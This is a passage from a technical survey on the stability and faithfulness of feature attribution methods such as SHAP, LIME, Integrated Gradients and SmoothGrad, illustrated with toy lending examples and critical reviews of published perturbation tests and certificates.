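Ana and Ben are clearly similar, so their case depends on the second premise. The model makes the same decision about both and gives them limits only $100 apart. But it responds to them differently, since another $50 of income would raise Ana's limit by $50 and do nothing for Ben. The jump in the gradient correctly reflects this difference, and a gradient-like attribution that was the same for both would be wrong about at least one of them. The jump also shows that Ana's gradient is valid only over a very small area, which is useful to know before applying it to anyone else.

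The jump in Integrated Gradients is harder to defend. The attributions are correct averages along each line, but the jump depends on a baseline that happens to lie exactly where income equals debt. Changing only the baseline, to a person with an income of $10,000 and no debt, removes nearly all of the jump. Ana then gets 0.900 for income and −0.999 for debt, and Ben gets 0.890 and −0.990.

SHAP's attributions don't jump between the two applicants, but its score of 0.4995 for Ben's income would mislead him if he took it to mean that a small raise would help, because the model's output is flat near his inputs. The score comes from comparing him with people who have no income or no debt. It is correct as a comparison, since with no debt he would have a limit of $99,900. SHAP is stable here because it uses the model's behaviour at inputs far from both applicants, where the two look almost the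 same.

There is a general result behind this. Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, prove that SHAP with a fixed baseline or marginal values satisfies

‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ ≤ 2√d · L · ‖x − x′‖

where d is the number of features and L is the model's own Lipschitz constant, the most its output can change per unit of change in the input. For the credit-limit model, L is √2 and d is 2, so the attribution can change by at most four times as much as the input. Gradients have a comparable guarantee only if the slope also changes gradually, and here it changes all at once.

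With conditional values, L becomes L + 2BM, where B is the largest size a prediction can have and M limits how quickly the likely values of the missing features change as the known features change. If one feature is almost a combination of the others, M can be very large, and conditional SHAP values may change abruptly even though the model is smooth.

*Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions* (Khan, Hill and colleagues, 2022) reaches a similar conclusion using the probability that a model is locally smooth. These results mean that the stability of some attributions depends largely on the model's stability. For instance, Lin and colleagues found that SHAP values became more stable when they trained networks with a penalty on large weights.

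### When the model itself is unstable

Whether an explanation should be stable when the model isn't may depend on its purpose. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola imagine an image classifier that relies on both the object and background noise, with different noisy pixels mattering in different images. A developer looking for faults needs to see those pixels, but someone who wants to learn about the objects might prefer an explanation that leaves the noise out. That explanation may need to be more stable than the model. Agarwal and colleagues argue that explanations should differ wherever the model behaves differently, which is what the developer needs.

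Kiourti and colleagues argue that older tests don't separate faults in the attribution method from faults in the model. These tests treat inputs as similar to the model if they look similar to people or have similar numerical values. When they added random noise of up to 0.05 to an image, the model misclassified about half of the copies, and with noise of up to 0.06 it misclassified 85%. An attribution that changed between those copies could have been describing the model accurately.

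To solve this, they train a generator network for each image that produces variants with the same predicted class and a similar logit. This removes some unfair comparisons, but it wouldn't exclude the comparison between Ana and Ben, whose scores differ by only 0.001. Even when two inputs have the same output, the same further change can affect their outputs differently. The condition on the output is also loose, because Kiourti and colleagues deliberately chose a large δ. Their published examples allow a logit difference of 5, which can multiply the odds of a class by about 148.

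### Constant explanations

A method that gives every input the same list scores perfectly on every measure in the table. Yeh and colleagues acknowledge this problem with their own measure, max-sensitivity, because a constant explanation has the lowest possible value. A stability score is therefore not evidence that an attribution describes the model.

One response is to reward attributions for changing when they should. Daroya, Sun and Maji, in *COSE*, test image classifiers with ordinary alterations such as flipping, rotating or brightening a picture. Consistency is the average similarity of the heat maps before and after an alteration that preserves the prediction. (If the picture was flipped, they flip the map back first.) Sensitivity is the average dissimilarity when the prediction changes, either because of an alteration or because they replaced the model with an earlier version from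 its training. They combine the two with a harmonic mean:

COSE = 2 × consistency × sensitivity / (consistency + sensitivity)

A constant map has a consistency of 1 and a sensitivity of 0, so its COSE is 0.

Daroya and colleagues report that consistency and sensitivity often conflict. Grad-CAM highlights broad regions, which hardly move when someone brightens a picture but also hide small changes in what the model is using. SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over many noisy copies of the input, picks out finer details but is less consistent.

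COSE assumes that an explanation should change whenever the predicted class does. This is reasonable for heat maps that explain the predicted class, since a map for "flamingo" and a map for "ibis" explain different classes. It doesn't work for the lender's linear model. Applicants who score −0.1 and 0.1 get different decisions, but the gradient is correctly 2 and −4 for both. In *Evaluating Sensitivity Consistency of Explanations*, Tan proposes a less rigid test, which hides random parts of an image, records how much the prediction and the explanation each change, and checks whether the same parts matter to both. The linear model's gradient would fail this test too, because it never changes.

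### Smoothing

Stability and faithfulness don't always conflict. Yeh and colleagues measure unfaithfulness, or infidelity, by how badly an attribution predicts the effect of a change I:

INFD(x) = E[(I · φ(x) − (f(x) − f(x − I)))²]

If Ben's income rose by $10,000, his limit would rise by $9,900. If his income fell by the same amount, his limit would stay at zero. The gradient predicts no change in either case. SmoothGrad with noise of $10,000 gives him about 0.497 for income and −0.497 for debt, so it predicts a rise or fall of $4,970. Neither method predicts well, but SmoothGrad's average squared error is half the gradient's. SmoothGrad is also much more stable, with a Lipschitz ratio between Ana and Ben of about 5.6, compared with 1,000 for the gradient. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves that SmoothGrad's ratio is at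 most the model's steepest slope divided by twice the noise, which is 7.1 here.

For a change of $50, the ranking reverses because the gradient correctly predicts that Ben's limit will stay at zero, while SmoothGrad predicts a change of $25. Smoothing replaces the slope at a point with the average slope over an area, so it helps when the changes of interest are about as large as that area.

Yeh and colleagues prove that smoothing can lower both sensitivity and infidelity under certain conditions, and their experiments with moderate smoothing mostly agree. Kiourti and colleagues, using a different measure of faithfulness, found that SmoothGrad was the second most stable method and the least faithful. Some of the disagreement may come from which changes were chosen, as it does for Ben.

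### Which inputs should count as similar

If Ben wants to use Ana's attribution to decide what to do, he and Ana count as similar only if the model would respond to the changes he could make in the same way for both of them. Getting the same decision and nearly the same score isn't enough. Choosing a stable method doesn't guarantee him good advice either, because for some models, provably, no attribution can be both stable and a reliable guide to changing the decision.

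A lender that wants to give consistent reasons for its refusals needs a different standard. It can treat applicants as similar if they got the same decision and differ only by amounts that nobody would consider relevant, such as $100 of income. SHAP's nearly identical lists for Ana and Ben meet this standard, provided that the lender presents them as comparisons with a stated baseline. If similar applicants still get sharply different reasons, the lender should check whether the model itself treats them very differently. If it does, a more stable explanation would only hide the problem.

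For a developer debugging the model, inputs are similar if the model processes them the same way internally. Relative representation stability comes closest to this definition of similarity. A jump in attribution between two inputs that look alike may be what the developer hopes to find. A scientist using the model to study a disease is less interested in such jumps. For the scientist, two patients are similar if their measurements differ by less than the measurement error, and an average over that range is more informative than the slope at one point.

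Researchers who compare attribution methods need to hold the model's behaviour constant, including its response to further changes, and to put the attributions in comparable units. Their results also apply only to the models they tested. Elangovan and Ting (2026) found in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model* that the stability ranking of three chest X-ray classifiers with nearly perfect accuracy changed with the attribution method.

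## What perturbation tests have found

A perturbation test alters an input in a controlled way and measures how much the attribution changes. The result shows how well one applicant's explanation applies to a very similar applicant. Most published tests use image classifiers, because a computer can change every pixel slightly without altering what a person sees.

### The steps of a test

The tester first chooses either an ordinary change, such as noise or a slight rotation, or the most damaging change that a search can find within a size limit. An attribution that withstands random noise may still fail under a change of the same size found by search.

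Next, the tester runs the model on the altered input and checks that the prediction is the same. If the prediction has changed, the correct attribution may have changed too. This check can exclude most of the sample. In the example where slight noise changed about half of the predictions, Kiourti and colleagues also tried normally distributed noise. When they raised its standard deviation from 0.03 to 0.04, the model classified only about 25 of 1,000 copies correctly.

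Tests that require only the same predicted class may not be strict enough. Kiourti and colleagues compared a well-trained classifier of small photographs (84% accuracy) with a barely trained one (57%). An older measure, which required only the same class, ranked Integrated Gradients last on the well-trained classifier and fourth on the other. Their measure, which also limits the change in the model's score, ranked the methods in the same order on both. However, it uses generated images for comparison, while the older measure uses training images, so the stricter condition may not fully explain the different results.

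The tester then recomputes the attribution with the same settings and reference data, and compares it with the original by value, rank or top features. These comparisons can disagree. In the SHAP reruns on Give Me Some Credit, small changes in the attribution scores often changed which feature ranked first.

Passing a perturbation test means that the attribution stayed much the same for the inputs and changes tried. It doesn't mean that the attribution is right, since a method that gave every input the same attribution would also pass. On Sengupta and colleagues' benchmark, mutual information was more reliable than gradient-based and Shapley-based methods, but it only measures how strongly each feature is associated with the model's output across a whole dataset and doesn't explain individual predictions.

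### Ruling out differences between runs

If a method draws random samples, the tester also needs to know how much its attributions vary on the unaltered input. Conti and colleagues provide a way to measure this. They run a method 50 times on one input, which gives each feature a distribution of scores, and then calculate how far apart the distributions of two features are:

d = 1 − (area under both curves) / (area under at least one curve)

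The result is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. Conti and colleagues require at least 0.9 before they trust the order of two features. For normal distributions with equal spread, the average scores must then be about 2.7 standard deviations apart. Two features that only just pass would still swap places in about 3% of runs if their scores vary independently.

The test covered 50 cases from each of four tabular datasets, with a random forest as the model. SHAP had at least as many reliably ordered top features as LIME in every case on two datasets, and in 96% and 74% of cases on the others. On the first two, SHAP's scores were practically identical in every run. Hwang and colleagues found much less steady scores, probably because they drew new reference rows for each run.

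A group of features can be reliable even when the order within it isn't. On customer cancellation data, LIME's top six features were clearly separated from the rest in about 60% of cases, while its top four were clearly separated in only about 30%. For many of these customers, it would be safer to report six features than four.

### Ordinary changes to images

Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar (2026), in *Feature Attribution Stability Suite*, computed about 6.4 million explanations to test four methods: Grad-CAM, LIME, Integrated Gradients and GradientSHAP, which approximates SHAP values by averaging gradients. They applied each method to four networks (three convolutional networks and a vision transformer) and three image collections (ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and COCO). They altered each picture in five ways:

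- rotating it by 15 degrees
- shifting it sideways by 20 pixels
- making it 1.5 times as bright
- adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.15, on a scale from 0 to 1
- compressing it heavily as a JPEG

The final score is the average of three measures of how similar two heat maps are, and it was computed only for pairs of pictures with the same predicted class. Structural similarity compares local patterns in the two maps. Rank agreement is a rank correlation rescaled so that 1 is an identical order and 0.5 is what random orders would give. Top-100 overlap is the number of values in both top-100 lists divided by the number in at least one of them.

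| Method | Structural similarity, ImageNet | Rank agreement, ImageNet | Top-100 overlap, ImageNet | Final score, ImageNet | Final score, CIFAR-10 | Final score, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.885 | 0.966 | 0.314 | 0.722 | 0.717 | 0.671 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.706 | 0.603 | 0.060 | 0.457 | 0.540 | 0.444 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.681 | 0.570 | 0.037 | 0.429 | 0.494 | 0.426 |
| LIME | 0.342 | 0.582 | 0.072 | 0.332 | 0.368 | 0.320 |

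Grad-CAM scored highest and LIME lowest on all three collections. The rescaling makes the weaker methods look better than they are. Without it, the 0.603 for Integrated Gradients becomes a rank correlation of about 0.21, compared with 0.93 for Grad-CAM. The overlap of 0.060 for Integrated Gradients means that only about 11 of the original top 100 values stayed in the top 100, while about 48 did for Grad-CAM. This test is very strict, since each map has 150,528 values, but it shows that the exact pixels Integrated Gradients highlights mostly change even when the picture is only slightly altered.

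Grad-CAM leads partly because its maps are coarse. Most of them started here as a grid of 7 by 7 cells, each covering 32 by 32 pixels. LIME is at a disadvantage because it first divides each picture into about 100 regions, and the region boundaries move when the picture changes.

The rotation scores are hard to interpret because Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar compared the heat maps pixel by pixel, without rotating the second map back. A method therefore loses points if the rotation moves a bird and the heat map correctly follows it, while a method that always highlighted the centre, whatever the picture, would lose none. Daroya and colleagues avoided this problem in their own test by flipping the map back before comparing.

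The supplement to *Feature Attribution Stability Suite* reports figures that conflict with the main paper. On ImageNet, between 36% and 68% of predictions stayed the same after rotation, depending on the network, and 70% to 73% stayed the same after noise was added. Fewer than 0.1% stayed the same after shifting, brightening or compression. With 40,000 images, that leaves fewer than 40 pairs for each of those three changes, but the main paper gives 553 as the smallest number of pairs in any condition.

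These survival rates are also strange. A 15-degree rotation moves everything more than 77 pixels from the centre by over 20 pixels and leaves black corners, so it should disturb a classifier at least as much as a 20-pixel shift. Yet hundreds of times as many predictions survived the rotation. An error in how the test applied the other three changes or checked the predictions could explain this.

The main paper and its supplement report different retention rates, meaning the share of predictions that stayed the same after the image was changed. The main paper's averages are 30.9% for rotation and 34.5% for noise, while the supplement's figures average about 49% and 56%. The main paper also gives rates of 63% for ImageNet and 29% for COCO, but the ImageNet figure matches an average over rotation and noise alone. Averaged over all five changes, the supplement's figures give about 25% for ImageNet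 and 27% for COCO.

Only the ImageNet results come from classifiers trained for their task. For CIFAR-10, Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar enlarged the images sevenfold and kept the ImageNet classes. For COCO, they replaced the networks' output layer with one for 80 classes and did no further training. On both datasets, a prediction counted as preserved if the network repeated its label, even though that label might be unrelated to the image.

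The reported scores are also inconsistent. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar state that every method was most stable on ImageNet, followed by CIFAR-10 and then COCO. In their table, only Grad-CAM follows this order, and the other three methods scored highest on CIFAR-10. They also report that Grad-CAM's ImageNet scores ranged from 0.790 to 0.829 across the four networks, which can't average to the 0.722 in the table.

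The ranking of the best and worst methods is more trustworthy than the exact scores. In the supplement, Grad-CAM was the most stable method and LIME the least stable in all 24 combinations of dataset, network and perturbation, excluding the three perturbations that changed almost every prediction. The size of Grad-CAM's lead varied, though. With noise added to ImageNet images, it beat Integrated Gradients by 0.28 on one convolutional network but by only 0.05 on the vision transformer.

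Rotation disturbed attributions more than noise did on ImageNet, but the supplement doesn't support the claim that it does so consistently. On CIFAR-10, Integrated Gradients was less stable under noise than under rotation for three of the four networks.

### Worst-case changes

Random noise rarely produces the change that would disturb an attribution most. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, searched for that change directly. They call an image's explanation fragile if another image can look the same to a person and get the same predicted label but a very different explanation.

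They found such pictures for plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, a method that passes credit backwards through a network. In their examples, the highlighted area moved to parts of the picture that a person would consider irrelevant. They worry about a doctor who uses a heat map to decide where to take a biopsy. If someone had tampered with the image, the doctor couldn't tell from the diagnosis, because it would be unchanged.

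Ghorbani and colleagues attribute this fragility to curvature. The gradient is always perpendicular to the model's contours, the lines along which its score is constant. If a contour is a circle of radius R, a step of length s along it leaves the score unchanged but turns the gradient by s/R radians. A step of 1 turns the gradient by about half a degree when the radius is 100, and by 57 degrees when the radius is 1. More generally, for a small change δ,

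∇f(x + δ) ≈ ∇f(x) + Hδ

where H is the Hessian, the matrix of the model's second derivatives. The score itself changes by about ∇f(x) · δ. A change at right angles to the gradient therefore barely affects the score, but it can alter the gradient a lot if H is large in that direction. A picture with 150,528 values has 150,527 independent directions at right angles to the gradient.

The lender's original linear model has no curvature, so no change of this kind exists for it. The model that set Ana's and Ben's credit limits bends only along the line where income equals debt. Dombrowski and colleagues also blamed geometry in their 2019 paper, *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*. More recent work cites it as evidence that standard networks are more sharply curved than necessary.

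If curvature is the cause, many of these altered attributions may be faithful, just as Ana's and Ben's different gradients were. Integrated Gradients reduces the variation, but much of it remains.

Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, try to remove more of it. Their method, ERIG, also follows a path from a baseline to the input. At each step k, it takes the change in the model's score, δf, and divides it among the features:

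φⱼ = Σₖ wⱼ · δfₖ, with wⱼ = exp(gⱼ²/τ) / Σᵢ exp(gᵢ²/τ)

Here g is the gradient at that step, and τ is a setting called the temperature. A higher temperature makes ERIG divide the change more evenly. Myana and colleagues prove an upper bound, proportional to 1/τ, on the part of the instability caused by shifting weights.

They then searched for the input changes that most altered the attribution without changing the prediction. The table gives the median of two measures over the tested images. Max-sensitivity is the absolute change in the attribution, and relative input stability is the relative change.

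| Network | Absolute change, Integrated Gradients | Absolute change, ERIG | Relative change, Integrated Gradients | Relative change, ERIG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet101 | 2.04 | 0.00013 | 117 | 1.0 |
| EfficientNet | 1.27 | 0.00090 | 65 | 14 |
| MobileNetV4 | 1.76 | 0.00091 | 41 | 11 |
| ViT-Base | 1.29 | 0.00032 | 52 | 4.4 |
| EVA-02 | 1.17 | 0.00023 | 66 | 4.1 |
| DeiT3 | 1.39 | 0.00014 | 78 | 1.9 |

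ERIG is between 1,400 and 16,000 times as stable as Integrated Gradients when measured by absolute change, and between 4 and 114 times as stable when measured by relative change. The relative figures are the fairer comparison because ERIG spreads the score over all the pixels, so its values are tiny and can only change by tiny amounts.

This stability can make attributions misleading or uninformative, as the lender's first applicant shows. Integrated Gradients gave her +10 for income and −40 for debt, with the average applicant as the baseline. At a temperature of 3, which Myana and colleagues recommend for images, ERIG would give her about −0.5 for income and −29.5 for debt. Income would then count slightly against her, although it raised her score. At a temperature of 1,000, she would get about −15 for each, an extremely stable result from which she could no longer tell which feature mattered.

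On images, ERIG did about as well as the best competing methods on three tests of faithfulness, which depend only on how the pixels are ranked. Myana and colleagues also tried a version that restores the sign of each pixel's gradient. This version located objects better than ERIG on two of three measures, but its maps shifted between 2 and about 200 times as much under random changes. Much of ERIG's stability therefore comes from discarding the direction of each feature's effect, information a loan applicant would want.

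On the same networks, random tests underestimated how far the maps could move. For Integrated Gradients, the search moved the maps roughly two to four times as far as the worst of 50 random changes within the same size limit. For ERIG, it moved them 13 times as far on EfficientNet and 9 times as far on MobileNetV4. ERIG remained the most stable method, but on those two networks it was much less stable than the random test had suggested.

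A search can also miss the worst case. On EVA-02, the largest relative change for Integrated Gradients was 66 in the search but 134 in the random test. The search was designed to change the map's direction, which isn't quite the same as maximising the relative change, and it had to preserve the prediction.

### Certificates

A certificate is a proof that covers every change of a stated kind, including those no search has tried. In *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing*, Xue, Alur and Wong (2023) certify the model's prediction as features are added to an explanation. They keep the highest-scoring features of a picture, blank out the rest, and run the model on what remains. They call the explanation stable if putting back any of the missing features leaves the predicted class unchanged.

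In one example, a vision transformer recognised a goldfish from the top quarter of the picture, but switched to "axolotl" when a single patch was put back. The example tests whether a prediction stays the same as more of the input is restored, which is a different property from whether an attribution stays the same when the input changes.

Checking every combination is impossible. With 196 patches and 49 of them in the explanation, there are 2¹⁴⁷ ways to put back the others. Xue and colleagues therefore replace the model with a smoothed version, which averages the predictions for many copies of the picture. In each copy, every patch has a probability λ of staying visible. An added patch can affect only the copies in which it is visible, so it can change the probability of any class by at most λ. If the leading class has probability p₁ and the runner-up has p₂, the prediction is safe for up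 to

r = (p₁ − p₂) / (2λ)

added patches. With probabilities of 0.7 and 0.2 and λ = 0.25, the certificate covers one patch. Even a completely confident model could get a certificate for only two, because the difference between the probabilities can't exceed 1. Covering ten patches would require λ to be 0.05 or less, so the model would typically see 5% of the picture at a time. Accuracy falls as λ does, and the guarantee applies only to the smoothed model. A hospital that uses the original model gets no guarantee from it.

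Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, settle for a weaker guarantee about the original model. They estimate the share of possible additions, up to a chosen size, that leave the prediction unchanged. To get within ε of the true share with probability 1 − δ, they need

N ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

random additions. For an error of at most 5 percentage points with 95% confidence, that is 738 runs of the model. If 59 random additions all preserve the prediction, one can be 95% confident that at most 5% of all additions would change it. Rare exceptions may still exist, so this wouldn't protect against someone who looks for them.

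Jin and colleagues tested 2,000 ImageNet images and found that explanations from LIME and SHAP were more stable in this sense than those from gradient-based methods. LIME came last in Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar's test, but the two results are compatible because LIME can select patches that are enough to determine the model's answer and still select different patches when the image changes.

Jin and colleagues also found that mild smoothing, with at least half of the patches visible on average, often improved stability with little loss of accuracy. They proved that smoothing multiplies the gap between 100% and their lower bound on the safe share by λ. For example, smoothing with λ = 0.5 raises a bound of 80% to 90%.

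*Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) certifies the heat map itself, which is closer to what a reader of the map needs. It treats the map as a segmentation, in which every pixel gets a label, and applies randomized smoothing, which averages over noisy copies of the input. For a classifier, this technique guarantees that the most common prediction among the noisy copies stays the same for every input within a certain distance. For a heat map, it gives a similar guarantee for the labels of individual pixels. The guarantee covers the smoothed map, not the map that the original method would have produced.

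### Tests on language models

Text can't be changed by tiny amounts the way an image's brightness can, so a tester has to add, remove or replace whole tokens, the words or word fragments that a language model processes. When Jin and colleagues applied their test to RoBERTa, an older language model, using tweets, the attribution methods were much harder to tell apart than they had been on images.

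*Explaining Large Language Models with gSMILE* (2025) added only one token to the end of a prompt and compared the sets of most important tokens before and after. The overlap, again the number of tokens in both sets divided by the number in either, was 0.62 for GPT-3.5, 0.45 for Llama 3.1 and 0.44 for Claude 2.1. If the sets stayed the same size, between about 60% and 77% of the important tokens remained important. The experiment used only ten prompts per model, which is too few to rank the models, and all three models are now old.

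Rewording a sentence is a more realistic test, but it replaces the features, so a tester can't compare scores token by token. *Beyond Unsafe Detection* (2026) avoids this problem by using larger units. Its task is to find which user messages, and which phrases in them, contributed to a safety failure in a long conversation with a language model. For the test, it paraphrased every user message, left the model's replies unchanged, and compared the attributions with labels marking the relevant evidence.

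The F1 score for finding the right messages fell 15 points, from 61.9 to 46.9 out of 100 (95% confidence interval for the drop, 8.9 to 21.5). F1 combines the share of flagged messages that were relevant with the share of relevant messages that were flagged. The score for finding the right phrases fell only from 91.4 to 88.0. In conversations with no relevant evidence, the rate of false attributions stayed at about 27%.

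This test is more informative than a comparison of two heat maps because the labels show that the attributions became less accurate, not just different. Keeping the replies fixed ensured that both attributions explained the same output. But the model might have answered the paraphrased messages differently, in which case the second attribution explains a failure that wouldn't have happened.

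## Whether an attribution holds in other regions of the input space

Perturbation tests compare an applicant with someone almost identical, but a loan officer who has read a few attributions usually wants to apply them to people in quite different circumstances. The attributions may not hold for those people, even if the model is fixed and the method gives the same result every time, because the effect of one feature may depend on the value of another.

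### A feature whose effect changes sign

Suppose the lender also finances building projects and wants long loans for long projects and short loans for short ones. Let x₁ be the length of the loan and x₂ the length of the project, both in years above or below the average. The score is

f(x) = x₁ · x₂

and the lender approves anyone who scores above zero. The table shows four applicants, who also serve as the reference data for SHAP.

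| Applicant | Loan, project | Score | Decision | Gradient: loan, project | SHAP: loan, project |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carla | 1, 2 | 2 | approve | 2, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Dev | 1, −2 | −2 | refuse | −2, 1 | −1, −1 |
| Eva | −1, −2 | 2 | approve | −2, −1 | 1, 1 |
| Finn | −1, 2 | −2 | refuse | 2, −1 | −1, −1 |

An extra year on the loan would raise Carla's score by 2 and lower Dev's by 2. Both gradients are correct, but a loan officer who concluded from Carla's gradient that longer loans raise scores would be wrong about Dev and Eva. Averaging the gradients doesn't solve the problem, because the average for loan length is zero even though loan length affects every applicant's score.

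The average SHAP attribution for loan length is also zero, but this is uninformative because SHAP attributions on a linear model always average to zero over the reference data. Each one is a weight times the feature's distance from its average. Analysts therefore usually average the absolute values, which gives 1 here and shows that loan length matters, but not whom it helps.

### Consistency and sufficiency

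Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz propose two tests of whether an explanation carries over to other inputs. In *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz, 2022), e(x) is the explanation for input x, f(x) is the predicted class, and x′ is another input drawn from the population of interest:

consistency at x = P( f(x′) = f(x), given that x′ receives the explanation e(x) )

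sufficiency at x = P( f(x′) = f(x), given that e(x) is true of x′ )

Suppose the lender tells Carla that it approved her because her loan is longer than average, and tells Dev that it refused him because his project is shorter than average. If no one else receives either explanation, both are perfectly consistent. But Dev's loan is also longer than average, so Carla's explanation is true of two applicants with different decisions, and its sufficiency is only 0.5. The explanation "Your loan and your project are both longer than average" would have a sufficiency of 1, but it covers only Carla.

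SHAP attributions are perfectly consistent, because completeness means that adding them to the average prediction gives the score. LIME attributions can be inconsistent, because two applicants can fall into the same bins and get the same local surrogate but different decisions. Gradients can be even less consistent. In the lender's original linear model, all applicants have the same gradients, 2 for income and −4 for debt. If the lender approves 70% of applicants, the consistency of that explanation is 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58.

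Even a perfectly consistent attribution can be unsafe to use as advice. Carla and Eva have the same SHAP attribution and the same decision, but a longer loan would help Carla and hurt Eva. Dasgupta and colleagues don't assess the sufficiency of attributions, because a list of scores doesn't specify which other inputs it applies to.

Consistency is also hard to measure when almost everyone gets a unique explanation. On Adult, a census dataset used to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000, the estimated consistency of SHAP was 0.02, although the true value is 1. Rounding the attributions to one decimal place raised the estimate to 0.95, because more people then shared an explanation.

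The result also depends on the population. Dasgupta and colleagues divided Adult so that one part had mostly lower earners. Anchors, a method that explains predictions with if-then rules, was the most consistent in that part, at 0.934, while SHAP was the most consistent in the other, at 0.885. About three quarters of the people in Adult are lower earners, which implies shares of roughly 90% and 50% in the two parts. Giving everyone the same explanation would therefore score about 0.83 in the first part but only 0.5 in the second, which makes SHAP's score the more impressive one.

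### Turning attributions into rules

People who read local explanations often form general rules from them without checking how well the rules hold. Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah (2022), in *EXSUM*, provide a way to check. A rule has two parts: a condition that selects some features, and a range in which their attributions should fall. Three measures describe its quality:

- Coverage is the share of all features that meet the condition.
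- Validity is the share of those features whose attributions fall in the range.
- Sharpness is the probability that a randomly chosen attribution falls outside the range.

Sharpness is necessary because any rule can reach 100% validity with a wide enough range.

The first example uses a language model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. In one review, the word "memorable" had a SHAP attribution of 0.48, which suggests the rule that every word more positive than "memorable" scores at least 0.48. The rule covered 1.6% of words and was 99.8% sharp, but only 3.1% valid. To reach 90% validity, the range had to start at −0.01, which reduced sharpness to 28.6%. This weaker rule shows little more than that very positive words rarely count against a positive verdict.

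Reading more explanations had limited benefit. Zhou and colleagues simulated several ways of forming rules about strongly positive words and about stop words such as "the" and "of". With ten reviews, only one combination of rule and procedure exceeded 80% validity. With 30 reviews, making a separate rule for each word produced more than 500 rules, which covered less than 60% of the words in new reviews.

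They then spent about three hours writing nine rules by hand, using 300 reviews and software that adjusted the ranges. On new reviews, the rules covered every word, and 89.4% of attributions fell in the predicted range, compared with about 74% expected for random attributions. More than a third of stop words had a noticeable effect, contrary to what one might naturally assume, since only 64% had attributions between −0.05 and 0.05.

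A second experiment used LIME on a model that decides whether two questions mean the same thing. When a word appeared in both questions, its two attributions should have been similar. For this to hold in 90% of cases, Zhou and colleagues had to allow a difference of 0.07 when the model judged that the questions had different meanings, and 0.18 when it judged that they had the same meaning. A rule learned from the first kind of prediction would therefore allow too small a difference for the second.

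### Comparing inputs with the same label

*Empirical Characterization of Rationale Stability Under Controlled Perturbations for Explainable Pattern Recognition* measures the average cosine similarity between lists of SHAP values for texts with the same label. On film reviews that three older language models hadn't trained on, the scores were 0.11 for BERT, 0.20 for RoBERTa and 0.006 for DistilBERT, out of a maximum of 1.

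Two positive reviews may share few words, and rarely in the same positions, so their lists would differ even if the model treated each word the same way everywhere. Scores this low therefore don't show that the models reason inconsistently. Replacing about a fifth of the words with synonyms lowered BERT's score from 0.110 to 0.095, but the lower score compares altered reviews only with one another, so it doesn't measure how much any review's attribution changed.

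The paper also reports very low faithfulness scores, but it defines them in two incompatible ways. Under one definition, the scores measure how much the model's confidence falls after hiding the five highest-ranked words. If the paper used that definition, the average fall was never more than 2.5 percentage points, so SHAP mostly failed to find words that the models depended on, and the similarity of its lists is weak evidence about the models.

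### Differences between demographic groups

An explanation method that works well on average can still work badly for a minority. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (2022) defines two measures of this for surrogate models, both based on fidelity, which is how well the surrogate reproduces the original model's predictions. The first is the difference between the average fidelity and the fidelity for the group where it is lowest. The second is the average difference in fidelity between groups.

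For example, the COMPAS dataset, used to predict whether defendants will reoffend, has 4,997 men and 1,175 women in the version that *Gender Bias in Explainability* (2025) uses. If a surrogate matched the model for 95% of the men and 80% of the women, its overall fidelity would be 92%. The first measure would be 12 percentage points and the second 15.

Studies have found such gaps in practice. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes a study of healthcare predictions in which SHAP and LIME explanations were significantly less faithful and less stable for minority patients. In another study, of image classifiers, Grad-CAM maps for men were more spread out and matched the relevant features less well.

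The healthcare result is clearer evidence of worse explanations because it concerns how well the explanations matched the model, whereas the Grad-CAM maps may have correctly shown that the classifier relied on irrelevant parts of the men's pictures. A fidelity gap may arise because the model is more complicated for one group, or because more of that group is near the decision boundary, where local surrogates can be distorted. In either case, good average fidelity doesn't justify relying on the explanations for everyone.

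### Dividing the input space into regions

Instead of looking for one rule that fits everyone, some methods search for regions in which a feature has nearly the same effect on everyone. Herbinger, Wright and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions*, introduce one called GADGET. In its simplest version, it works as follows:

1. For each person, vary one feature across its range, keep the others fixed, and record the predictions as a curve. Shift each curve so that its average is zero.
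2. Average the curves and add up the squared distances between each curve and the average. If the feature doesn't interact with any other, the sum is zero.
3. Try splitting the data at different values of each feature. Repeat the first two steps in both parts and keep the split with the smallest total.
4. Split the parts again in the same way, until the curves agree well enough or there are too many regions to be useful.

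For the four building-loan applicants, the curves for loan length are straight lines. The slope is 2 for Carla and Finn and −2 for Dev and Eva, so the average curve is flat. Splitting by project length puts Carla and Finn in one region and Dev and Eva in the other, so the curves within each region have the same slope.

Herbinger and colleagues tested GADGET on a neural network trained on 500 simulated cases. The true effect of x₁ was 3 per unit when x₃ was positive and −3 otherwise. The average curve for x₁ was almost flat, but GADGET found a split at x₃ = −0.003, which removed about 98% of the variation between the curves.

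Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2024), in *Tackling the XAI Disagreement Problem with Regional Explanations*, apply the same idea to disagreements between explanation methods. If a model is a sum of one-feature functions, SHAP agrees with two other common methods: average curves like GADGET's, and permutation importance, which measures how much predictions change when a feature's values are replaced with random ones. Their method, FD-Trees, can therefore choose splits that minimise the model's distance from such a sum:

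E[ (f(x) − c − Σ fⱼ(xⱼ))² ]

where c is the average prediction and fⱼ is the average effect of feature j on its own. After splitting, they recompute SHAP with reference data from the same region. Carla's attributions would change from 1 and 1 to 2 for loan length and 0 for project length, because everyone in her region has an equally long project.

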